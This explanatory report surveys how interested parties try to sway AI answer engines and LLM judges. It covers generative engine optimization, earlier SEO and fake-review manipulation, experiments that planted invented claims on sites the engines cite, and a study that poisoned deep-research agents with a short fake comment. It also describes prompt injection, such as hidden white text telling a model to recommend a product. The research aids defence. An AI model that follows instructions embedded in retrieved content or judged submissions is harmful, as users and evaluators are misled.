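# How interested parties optimize content to sway AI answer engines and AI evaluators

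## How AI answer engines and AI evaluators work, and who tries to sway them

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web and returns one written answer with a few cited sources. Examples include ChatGPT search and Google AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many Google result pages. An AI evaluator, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores, ranks or screens submissions such as papers, job applications or the answers of other models. The people who write the text that these systems sort often have a stake in the result, so they have a reason to write for the system as well as for the reader.

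An interested party is anyone who gains if the system favors a particular text, product, person or claim. Interested parties have long practiced search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing pages or links to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO), a name that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, means writing or placing content so that answer engines cite or repeat it. Both raise the worry known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once people optimize for it. For example, if an engine favors pages with precise figures because careful authors tend to supply them, careless authors will start supplying figures too.

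### One question through an answer engine

Answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch documents, select passages, and have a language model write an answer from those passages. If someone asks ChatGPT which cordless drill to buy, however, it may skip the search because the model already has some information about power tools from its training. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, reports an audit in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs involved no web search.

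If the engine does search, the model first rewrites the question. The drill question might become "best 18V cordless drill review" and "brushless drill torque comparison". Google calls this query fan-out. In its example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model also searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it works, for up to 80 questions in four model settings between March and July 2026. In three of the four settings, no observed run searched for the user's exact words. The averages per answer were:

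| ChatGPT setting | Searches | Main candidate pages | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39 | 5.9 |
| 5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 19 | 5.6 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 74 | 7.8 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23 | 6.5 |

These figures are rough, because the 5.2 and 5.4 rows rest on about 30 questions each and the last column includes supporting pages that the reader may not see listed separately. Citation counts also differ a good deal between engines. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten platforms and counted 6.5 citations per question on Qwen, 12.6 on ChatGPT and 52 on Grok.

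For the drill, the candidates would be a mix of manufacturers' pages, shop listings, magazine tests and forum threads. A reranker then scores these documents for relevance and credibility, reorders them, and decides which few reach the language model. Outsiders cannot see the scores or the cutoff. The model more often reads passages than whole pages, so the extract that the search returns probably matters. Jiang and colleagues found that about one in six cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with fewer than one in fifty uncited ones, though they treat length as a signal, not a cause. Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches its citations.

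AI answer engines do most of their sorting of pages when they search, before they write an answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) followed 651 questions about US home internet for 90 days, then replayed them through the engines' programming interfaces to see which pages each search returned. Every page ChatGPT cited had come from its own search. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations, compared with 2.8% for the properties of the pages. They used a small ChatGPT model, and these shares could differ for larger ones, but the larger models also retrieve pages before citing them.

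Martinez writes the whole chain as a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

Suppose the engine searches in 42% of runs, retrieves a drill maker's page in 40% of those, and cites it in 30% of the runs that retrieve it. The engine then cites the page in about 5% of its answers. Better writing that doubles the 30% to 60% raises this to about 10%, but it has no effect if the search never finds the page.

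Outsiders can influence what goes into the rewriting step and the reranker, though they have no access to the steps themselves. A drill maker can choose which sites to publish on, word its pages to match the searches the model is likely to write, and shape the passage the model will read. It can also attempt prompt injection, which is text in a document or link that a language model treats as an instruction instead of as material to read. Finally, it can try to spread text that ends up in training data, because the model also draws on its memory when it answers. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT added brands from its memory to its searches, and that 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. In their controlled experiments, swapping brand names changed the model's ranking of products with identical facts.

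### The AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is simpler than an answer engine and usually has no search step. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples, along with a context of instructions, criteria and perhaps worked examples, and returns a score, label, ranking or written rationale.

*Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a paper on software that writes literature surveys, prints a condensed version of its judge's instructions. They tell the model to act as an expert reviewer, use only the supplied pages and evidence, and give a whole-number score and a rationale for each criterion. A score of 5 means the work is close to submission quality. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, receives the exam task, a reference solution and the solution to grade, but isn't told who or what wrote that solution. Its marks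 on each criterion add up to a score out of 100, and 50 is a pass.

The author of a submission controls only the submission, but this still gives them considerable influence. The model reads the submission as text alongside its instructions, and many evaluators, such as those screening job applications, have no reference solution to compare it with. An author can guess what the rubric rewards and include it, or address the model directly through prompt injection. Both tactics are more useful when there is a pass mark, because a small increase in score can then change the outcome. If the pass mark is 50, for example, an answer that merits 48 points needs only two more to pass.

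### Who wants what

*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks of GEO, uses an invented question about office chairs to describe four parties, who also appear in the drill example. The user wants neutral advice, and the company that runs the engine wants to give a good answer. The retailer wants its product in that answer, and the GEO provider wants exposure for the retailer because that is what it charges for. Beyond these four, publishers want citations that bring readers, and a government may want its account of an event presented as fact.

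The stakes are more personal with AI evaluators. A researcher wants a paper accepted, and a job applicant wants an interview. AI developers also want high scores, because LLM judges grade many of the tests developers use to compare their models.

These interests don't have to conflict. A buyer who needs a good drill and a company that makes one both benefit from a page that clearly states the torque and battery life. The problem is that companies with mediocre drills can use the same techniques.

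### Why one answer raises the stakes

A manufacturer that manipulates one link in a list of ten still has nine rivals on the screen, but when an AI writes the answer, it compares the sources before the reader sees anything. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes this as a move from choosing among sources to reading a single answer in one voice. Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that Google AI Overviews had spread from 7 countries to 229. The AI answers also varied less in content than ordinary results did, in every category of question.

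Few readers open the sources that AI answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. Those are correlations, but Agarwal and Sen also found that Overviews reduced clicks in a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, described in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives their estimate that Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), a laboratory-style study of conversational search with 394 people, most participants opened none of the sources. Citations still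 seem to make people trust AI answers more. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which reference links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

Wen and colleagues also point out that only the top few documents reach the model, so a small change in a page's retrieval score can get a previously absent product recommended to many users at once. They argue that citations don't make an answer as open to challenge as a list of search results, because the links show only what the engine selected, not the candidates it passed over. This seems right, although a results page doesn't explain its ranking either; its reader can at least scroll down to see the lower-ranked candidates.

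When Jiang and colleagues put the same question to ChatGPT 20 times, between 41% and 45% of the candidate pages turned up in only one run, and fewer than 10% turned up in 14 or more. Optimizing a page can therefore improve its odds of appearing but can't guarantee it a top spot. The websites behind the pages recurred more reliably than the pages themselves, which is a reason to spread content over many pages and sites and gives an advantage to those who can afford to do so.

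### From clearer writing to hidden instructions

As Wen and colleagues observe, honest and dishonest optimizers pursue the same objective but accept different constraints. The technique alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an optimizer is honest. Adding a statistic to a page, for example, can be good practice or fraud, depending on whether the statistic is true.

Martinez proposes four tests that a change to a page must pass. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform its reader and contain no hidden commands to the model. The author must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

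A drill maker that moves its torque figure to the top of the page and links to the laboratory report passes all four tests. If it pays a blogger for a favorable hands-on test and nobody labels the article as paid, it fails on disclosure, even if every sentence is accurate. If it invents a test result, it fails on truth and verification. If it uses white text on a white background to instruct the model to always recommend this drill, it fails the test on hidden commands.

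Undisclosed promotion is probably the hardest of these to deal with. Wen and colleagues argue that defenses against false or malicious content will mostly miss it, because much commercial optimization is accurate text that breaks no platform's policy. The engine then presents a seller's paid promotion as independent evidence.

Research on the dishonest end of this range often uses two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the manipulator wanted. It means little without a baseline. If an engine recommends a drill in 50 of 100 runs after an attack, the attack had a much larger effect if the earlier figure was 5 than if it was 45. The false positive rate is the share of honest items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a 2% rate would mean wrongly flagging 200 of 10,000 honest job applications.

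### The GEO industry and the quarrel over its name

The market for these services has grown quickly. The New York company Profound, founded in 2024, sells software that tracks how often AI systems mention a brand, and in what context. Its September 2026 funding round nearly doubled its February valuation, to $1.8 billion, and took its total funding past $335 million, according to *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility* (Stanciuc, 2026). Profound (2026) reported having more than 700 large companies as customers in February, including over a tenth of the Fortune 500. A smaller rival, Peec AI, was reportedly raising money in June at a valuation of $200 million, double that of eight months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Peec AI doubles its valuation to $200M on GEO bet*). Cheap services are also available, and Liu and colleagues bought a GEO service for $14.

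People disagree about whether any of this differs from SEO. Google tells website owners that its AI features rest on its core search ranking, that ordinary SEO still applies, and that they can ignore many of the "hacks" sold under the new names. According to PPC Land, John Mueller of Google warned in August 2025 that aggressive promotion of the acronyms may be a sign of spam tactics. Microsoft, however, has adopted the term GEO. *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes the preview as an early step toward GEO tools, and Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's guidelines now define GEO and caution that it doesn't guarantee citations.

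The evidence partly supports both sides. Chen and Koudas found that the engines' searches, even those of Google's own Gemini, rarely returned the pages that Google or Bing returned. Martinez cites an audit in which 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten ordinary results. A high Google ranking for the drill question is therefore a poor predictor of whether a page will appear in the answer, partly because the engine has searched for something else. But the evidence supports Google's skepticism about the recommended tricks. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages with question-and-answer blocks or special markup earned more citations because popular websites use those features more. The advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website.

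## How search rankings and online reviews were manipulated before AI

Sellers wrote content to influence search rankings and online reviews long before anyone wrote for answer engines. Search companies and review sites have tried to stop this manipulation for about two decades, and researchers have measured much of what happened, including which defenses lasted.

### From keywords to links

Early search engines ranked a page mainly by the words on it, so the easiest way to move a page up was to add words to it, a practice called keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page in a color that visitors can't see. People who search for those words then land on the site. Spammers also put keywords in web addresses, because many engines gave extra weight to words there.

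Links were harder to fake, because they usually come from someone else's site. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, presented Google as a prototype that made heavy use of links and covered at least 24 million pages. Its PageRank algorithm treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have strong support themselves. The score r of a page p is

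r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. Here ω(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a damping factor, usually 0.85. At that value, each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives a fixed 0.15/N.

That allowance made PageRank vulnerable, because anyone can create pages. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N. Suppose a drill maker creates 100 such pages, each with a single link to its product page, an arrangement called a link farm. The product page receives 100 × 0.85 × 0.15/N, or 12.75/N, and its own allowance brings it to 12.9/N. This is 86 times the score of an unlinked page, although only the drill maker has linked to it. If the product page links back to all 100 pages, part of its score returns to it through them, and the multiple rises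 to about 310.

A single link from a popular page could raise a page's score as much as the drill maker's 100 pages together. This would happen if, for example, the popular page scored 1,000 times as much as an unlinked page and had ten links. Spammers therefore also sought links from reputable sites. They posted links on unmoderated message boards or built what Gyöngyi and colleagues call honey pots, which are pages with useful content, such as copies of Unix documentation, and hidden links to spam. Other sites linked to the documentation and unknowingly raised the spam pages' scores.

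These methods worked. Gyöngyi and colleagues divided the sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003 into 20 bands by PageRank and checked a sample from each by hand. Almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second-highest band were spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth bands.

### Starting from sites that people have checked

TrustRank, the remedy they proposed, keeps the PageRank formula but gives the fixed allowance only to sites that a person has checked and judged good. It assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Trust spreads through links from the checked sites, called seeds, and weakens with each link. The drill maker's 100 pages now receive no allowance. Unless trust reaches one of them through a chain of links from a seed, they have nothing to pass on, so the farm is worth zero.

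Checking sites takes time, so the choice of seeds matters. Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted seeds from which trust could reach many other sites, and they found candidates by running PageRank with every link reversed. Many spam sites also ranked near the top of this list, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, dropped those that no major directory listed, examined the first 1,250 that remained and kept 178 that had an identifiable institution or company behind them.

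Those few seeds were enough to reorder 31 million sites. The top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank band fell seven bands on average under TrustRank. However, the same researcher judged both the seeds and the test sites, although he had trained by watching search-company experts.

TrustRank has two weaknesses that matter for any defense based on reputation. First, more than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of zero unless they were seeds, whether they were honest newcomers or spam. Second, spam pages can gain trust through links from good pages. In the paper's small worked example, a spam page with one such link outscores two of the four good pages. TrustRank also makes links from trusted sites more valuable, which gives spammers more reason to buy them, steal them or get them by deception.

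### What Google's updates achieved

*Topical TrustRank*, a later refinement, notes that no single method detects every kind of spam. Google later released filters for both content and links. Its Panda update of February 2011 demoted sites with thin or copied content, including "content farms" that published cheap articles in bulk to match popular searches. Google said that Panda noticeably changed 11.8% of US searches. The Penguin update of April 2012 demoted sites that stuffed keywords or took part in link schemes, and Google said it affected about 3.1% of English-language searches. Neither figure measures how many searches gave better results.

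Because Penguin demoted sites with spam links, a company could also hurt a competitor's ranking by buying such links to the competitor's site. Google released a tool in October 2012 that let site owners disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount spam links instead of demoting the whole site. This protected innocent sites, but it also meant that spammers lost little more than the price of the links when Google caught them.

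Outsiders can track the results of these filters without seeing how they work. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google (through Startpage, a privacy service) in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They mainly looked at affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader buys the product. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses simple text matching to rank pages from ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages.

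| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | not classified |

Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive wording. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links at that position was −0.99, but a correlation between averages can't predict where a given page will rank.

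Not all of the gap in the table is due to spam, because serious product testers use affiliate links too, and reviews made up a smaller share of ChatNoir's results (39%, against 54% on Google). But of the 45 sites the researchers classified for Google, they counted only one as a genuine review site, 14 as magazines, seven as farms for low-effort reviews and four as outright spam.

Google's updates helped for a while. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, but affiliate pages slowly regained ground before the next one. The largest drop was on Bing, where the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Over the same year, the vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on every engine. The filters seem to have been better at removing blatant spam than at finding good reviews.

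Later evidence is more limited but similar. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports that the three core updates and two spam updates Google completed during the study period had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in its results. But only 35.7% of the pages that Google returned for a given search in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. The average could also hide improvements for particular kinds of search.

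Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026 and may now also be interfering with optimizers' measurements. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September Google has served altered result pages to suspected rank trackers, the software that SEO firms use to monitor positions. Ahrefs, which sells such software, put the affected share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. If the reports are right, optimizers have lost some of the feedback they learn from, and a study like that of Bevendorff and colleagues would be harder to repeat.

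### The trade in fake reviews

A review platform has an advantage over a search engine because it controls who can post and can see what each account does. Researchers usually can't see account activity, so Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious, about 16% of some 316,000 reviews of Boston restaurants. Suspicious positive reviews were more common for restaurants that had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and less common for chains, which depend less on Yelp. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious negative reviews.

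This approach wrongly counts fake reviews as honest if they are convincing enough to pass the filter. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught soliciting reviews, and found a pattern that supported their main results.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) directly observed how Amazon sellers bought fake reviews. Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the study found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. A seller told each recruit which words to search for on Amazon, so the purchase looked natural. The recruit bought the product, often waited about ten days, posted a five-star review with photos, and received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment averaging $6.24.

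Research assistants identified roughly 1,500 of these products between October 2019 and June 2020. The median product already had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars when its seller was first seen recruiting.

At a given price, a fake review is a better investment for a cheaply made product than for one that costs more to make. Suppose a seller lists a drill at $25 and makes it for $15. Refunding a buyer in exchange for a review costs the seller the $15 drill plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If a better drill costs $20 to make and sells for the same price, each sale earns only $3 and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

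Ratings and sales rose temporarily. The average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 at the peak, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. After recruitment ended, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews increased by roughly 70%, according to the final version of the study in He (2023), *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later. These figures suggest that buyers mostly got something worse than they had expected, whereas some economists had argued that fake reviews might work like advertising and help good new products get noticed.

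Amazon found many of the fakes, eventually deleting about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for products whose sellers the researchers hadn't seen recruiting reviewers. The 23% is hard to interpret because it could include fakes bought elsewhere and honest reviews removed by mistake. The bigger problem was that sellers had usually made the extra sales by the time Amazon acted. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days and the mean was over 100, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less.

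In mid-March 2020 Amazon purged reviews on a large scale and without the usual delay, which shows what faster deletion could do. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers gained almost no reviews, and their products' sales-rank numbers rose by about 22%, meaning the products ranked lower. Products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%. The comparison adjusts for weekly changes that affected all products, so the direction of the result is probably right. Its exact size is less certain because the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic in the US, and only 48 products remained in the purged group after matching for age, ratings and number of reviews.

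### Reviews written by AI

Much of the trouble of faking reviews was in paying people to write convincing ones, a step that language models have removed. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people asked to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. The language models tested did no better, though they made different mistakes. They classified most reviews as real, while people were too suspicious of praise and too ready to believe fake complaints. Newer models may be better at detecting fake reviews, but they are also better at writing them.

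It is harder to establish whether sellers actually use AI this way, because nobody can reliably label the reviews. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for indirect evidence in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones around ten dates when OpenAI cut prices or released models. If fakers use AI, unverified reviews should change more after those dates.

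In the following seven days, unverified reviews became more negative, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings relative to verified reviews of the same companies. The effect came from new models rather than price cuts. It was modest, and strongest for companies with very few or very many reviews.

Lerman and colleagues think that companies were probably attacking their competitors. They also acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise, which would leave mostly fake criticism. Unhappy customers may also have used the new models to write genuine complaints. The study is decent evidence that AI changed what people post, but weaker evidence of who posted it or why.

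### Which defenses lasted

Making manipulation expensive works only if it burdens cheats more than honest people. Amazon's "verified purchase" label didn't do this for self-promotion, because sellers refunded the purchase. In He's data, 98% of deleted reviews carried the label, compared with 96% of those that stayed up. Requiring a purchase works much better against attacks on competitors. As He and Hollenbeck point out in their Facebook study, the attacker must pay the competitor's full price and gains only a small share of the competitor's lost sales. This fits the Trustpilot result, where the extra negativity appeared among unverified reviews.

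Account data has held up better than review text as evidence of fake reviews. Sellers wanted reviewers with US accounts and a history of reviews, who are in limited supply. One of the researchers told Nautilus that products with fake reviews must therefore share reviewers, which creates unusual clusters that analysts can detect with high accuracy. Amazon's March 2020 purge also focused more on particular reviewers than on particular products. Using AI to vary the wording of reviews doesn't hide that the same accounts posted them. Looking for shared reviewers would become much less effective if sellers could cheaply create many accounts with believable histories.

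Penalties have been tried less. Research found no sign that Amazon banned sellers or products for buying reviews, and the products kept their improved positions in Amazon's search results for weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. One proposal is to demote a product when Amazon deletes its fake reviews, which could make a profitable tactic very unprofitable. But a competitor might buy obvious fakes for an honest seller to get it punished, a problem Google also faced with Penguin. Legal penalties are newer, and a US rule against buying and selling fake reviews took effect in October 2024.

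Other measures mostly shifted the manipulation elsewhere. Facebook periodically deleted the recruitment groups, but they quickly reappeared. In search, manipulators moved onto reputable sites. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites in Google's results, which suggests that low-quality review sections on trusted sites were profitable. Fortune (2024) wrote of "SEO parasites" that exploit legitimate sites. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives examples that promote weight-loss pills and payday loans. It also defends Google's policy against the practice, a policy the European Union is investigating.

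Some of the old spam still reaches answer engines. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that publishes for AI systems, search spammers typically had to run or hack websites and build links to them, and then still needed a person to visit the page. That visit is no longer necessary, because an answer engine can pass on a claim from a page that no human has read.

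## Publishing on the sites that answer engines cite

The simplest way to get a claim into an AI answer is to publish it on a site that the engine already cites. A drill maker can ask ChatGPT twenty questions about drills, note which sites the answers cite, open an account on one of them, post an article praising its own drill, and check the answers again over the following days. This takes no technical skill and no inside access to the engine. Many of these sites let ordinary users publish, including Reddit and Baijiahao, an article site owned by the Chinese search company Baidu.

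Liu and colleagues tested each step of this route on live answer engines between March and April 2026.

### Which sites the engines cite

The researchers asked ten engines 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English. The questions covered product advice, technical facts, news and opinions. The engines were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, and the Chinese services DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. Their answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 different sites.

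Citations were much more concentrated on a few sites in some engines than in others. DeepSeek's 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of its citations, while Wenxin's top 20 received 70.8%, including 20% for Baijiahao alone. ChatGPT's most-cited site, Wikipedia, received 3.2%. These shares are higher for narrower subjects, and ChatGPT's top site received up to 8.2% within a single type of question.

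Ownership explains some of this. Wenxin, which Baidu runs, gave Baidu's sites 24.4% of its citations, almost 14 times the share those sites received from the other engines. Doubao favored the sites of its owner, ByteDance, to a similar degree. On average, two engines shared only about seven of their top 20 sites, so a publisher who finds the right site for one engine may need a different site for another.

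### Who can publish there

On average, about 13 of an engine's top 20 sites accept posts from ordinary users, so a newcomer can try to publish on them. Ordinary users didn't necessarily write the cited pages, though, since a cited YouTube video could come from a national broadcaster.

Liu and colleagues tested how hard it is to publish on these sites by trying to register three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting. Most required little more than an email address or a phone number, and 18 of the 22 published posts within minutes or with no visible review.

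The other sites were harder to publish on. Yahoo accepts articles only from partner media. Toutiao, which Doubao cited most, requires an account with at least 1,000 followers. Reddit, which Google AI and Grok cited most, requires karma, the points users earn when others upvote them, and its moderators delete many posts.

### What happened to the posts

The researchers then wrote articles on three topics: a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks, which had no earlier trace on the web; a fictional ergonomic keyboard; and the existing debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers, on which they took a position. Each article contained made-up details, such as a statistic from a nonexistent institute, so that the researchers could recognize its content in an answer. They posted one article per topic on each of nine sites and questioned the ten engines daily for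 a week.

| Topic | Engines that cited a post | Answers citing a post, after the first citation | Answers repeating a made-up detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages in the table overstate a publisher's chances. They count answers only from the day an engine first cited a post, and leave out engines that never cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a made-up detail. If each topic accounted for a third of those answers, the citation rates were about 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion.

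DeepSeek cited none of the posts, and Qwen cited the keyboard and opinion posts but never the concept posts. Engines didn't always use the content of the posts they cited. Once Perplexity started citing the concept posts, it cited them in 37% of its answers but repeated none of the made-up details. Those details appeared in 6% of Google AI's answers and 10% of ChatGPT's, compared with 53% of Grok's and 66% of Doubao's.

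A second test used ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a television show, with three posts each. Of all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a made-up detail. No answer cited the posts about one topic, an aroma storage box, apparently because the engines misread its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek again cited nothing. These percentages are better estimates of a publisher's chances than those in the table, because they include every engine from the first day, but they apply only to things that nobody else has written about.

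Doubao first cited the concept on day one, and ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted all the articles after day 11, but Doubao still cited the concept on each of the next four days. A site that removes a promotional post may therefore act too late to keep it out of answers, much as Amazon often deleted fake reviews after the seller had made the extra sales.

### One good site or many posts

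These tests don't show whether the choice of site matters. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. The researchers posted one on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site that the engines rarely or never cited.

The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first in all five pairs. The researchers then added more posts on the less-cited sites to see how many it would take to catch up. The best of those sites needed 20 posts before any engine cited one. On a WordPress site the researchers hosted themselves, no engine cited any of the 40 posts within a week.

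Adding posts on a good site helped, but with diminishing returns. One post on Sohu, a Chinese media site, received 24 citations across the ten engines, while 20 posts received 128, about five times as many. The comparison is rough because each number of posts was tested on a different invented topic. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the posts. The pairs and the Sohu test both suggest that a publisher should choose the site before deciding how many posts to publish.

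People can also pay a vendor to do this work. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. Within another hour, Doubao was citing one of the Sohu posts and repeating its made-up details.

Four of the 13 posts were on Toutiao, the site that requires 1,000 followers. The vendor used older accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. Barriers that stop new accounts may therefore do little against a seller who keeps a stock of established ones. But this was one purchase on one harmless topic with no competing pages, and the confirmed citation came from one engine, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

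### A false article on a personal site

The failure of the WordPress posts is surprising, because the best-known test of this kind succeeded with a single page on a personal site. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He invented a contest in South Dakota, ranked himself first, and published the article on his own website. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, he described the site as basically a business card.

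Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact. Claude, Anthropic's model, didn't repeat it, but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that it may have been slower to pick up the page. Some early answers warned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it wasn't satire, which seemed to work. He says the false answer lasted for weeks. Google's and ChatGPT's answers had changed by the time Gizmodo checked.

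Germain also invented a group of traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them during the recording, the AI Overview described two of them by name.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. They also objected that nobody asks which journalist eats the most hot dogs. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in May Google added a mention of attempts to manipulate AI answers to its spam policy, and that the company calls this a clarification of existing rules.

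Competition is the most likely reason that Germain succeeded where the WordPress posts failed. No other page ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, so a search for the topic could return little else. The WordPress posts described real places that other people had written about, and they also competed with the matching article on a site that the engines preferred. The choice of engines can't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also questioned ChatGPT and Google AI.

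Germain's site may also have had an advantage because it already existed and belonged to a reporter with a public profile. Search engines can take more than a week to index a new site. Publishing the hot dog article on a new site would help to separate the two explanations.

Germain's test demonstrated that one page can be enough to sway an answer engine, but it gives no success rate. Liu and colleagues' figures give a better idea of how often to expect this.

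### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

A publisher can add text to a page that already appears in search results instead of competing to get a new page there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this approach on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations.

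A single bad page can still influence an agent that runs many searches, because the searches often return the same pages. The study tested three open-source agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food in Austin. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages they retrieved, and most of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. In the product-comparison topic, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 differently worded questions.

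For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-generated page that turned up most often. They simulated a comment on it by editing the search results before the agent received them, without posting anything online. The comment was about 13 words long and recommended something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. It appeared in the snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result.

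The chance that a report names the fake restaurant is the chance that the search returns the altered page, multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses the recommendation:

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fake item, when returned | Report named the fake item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

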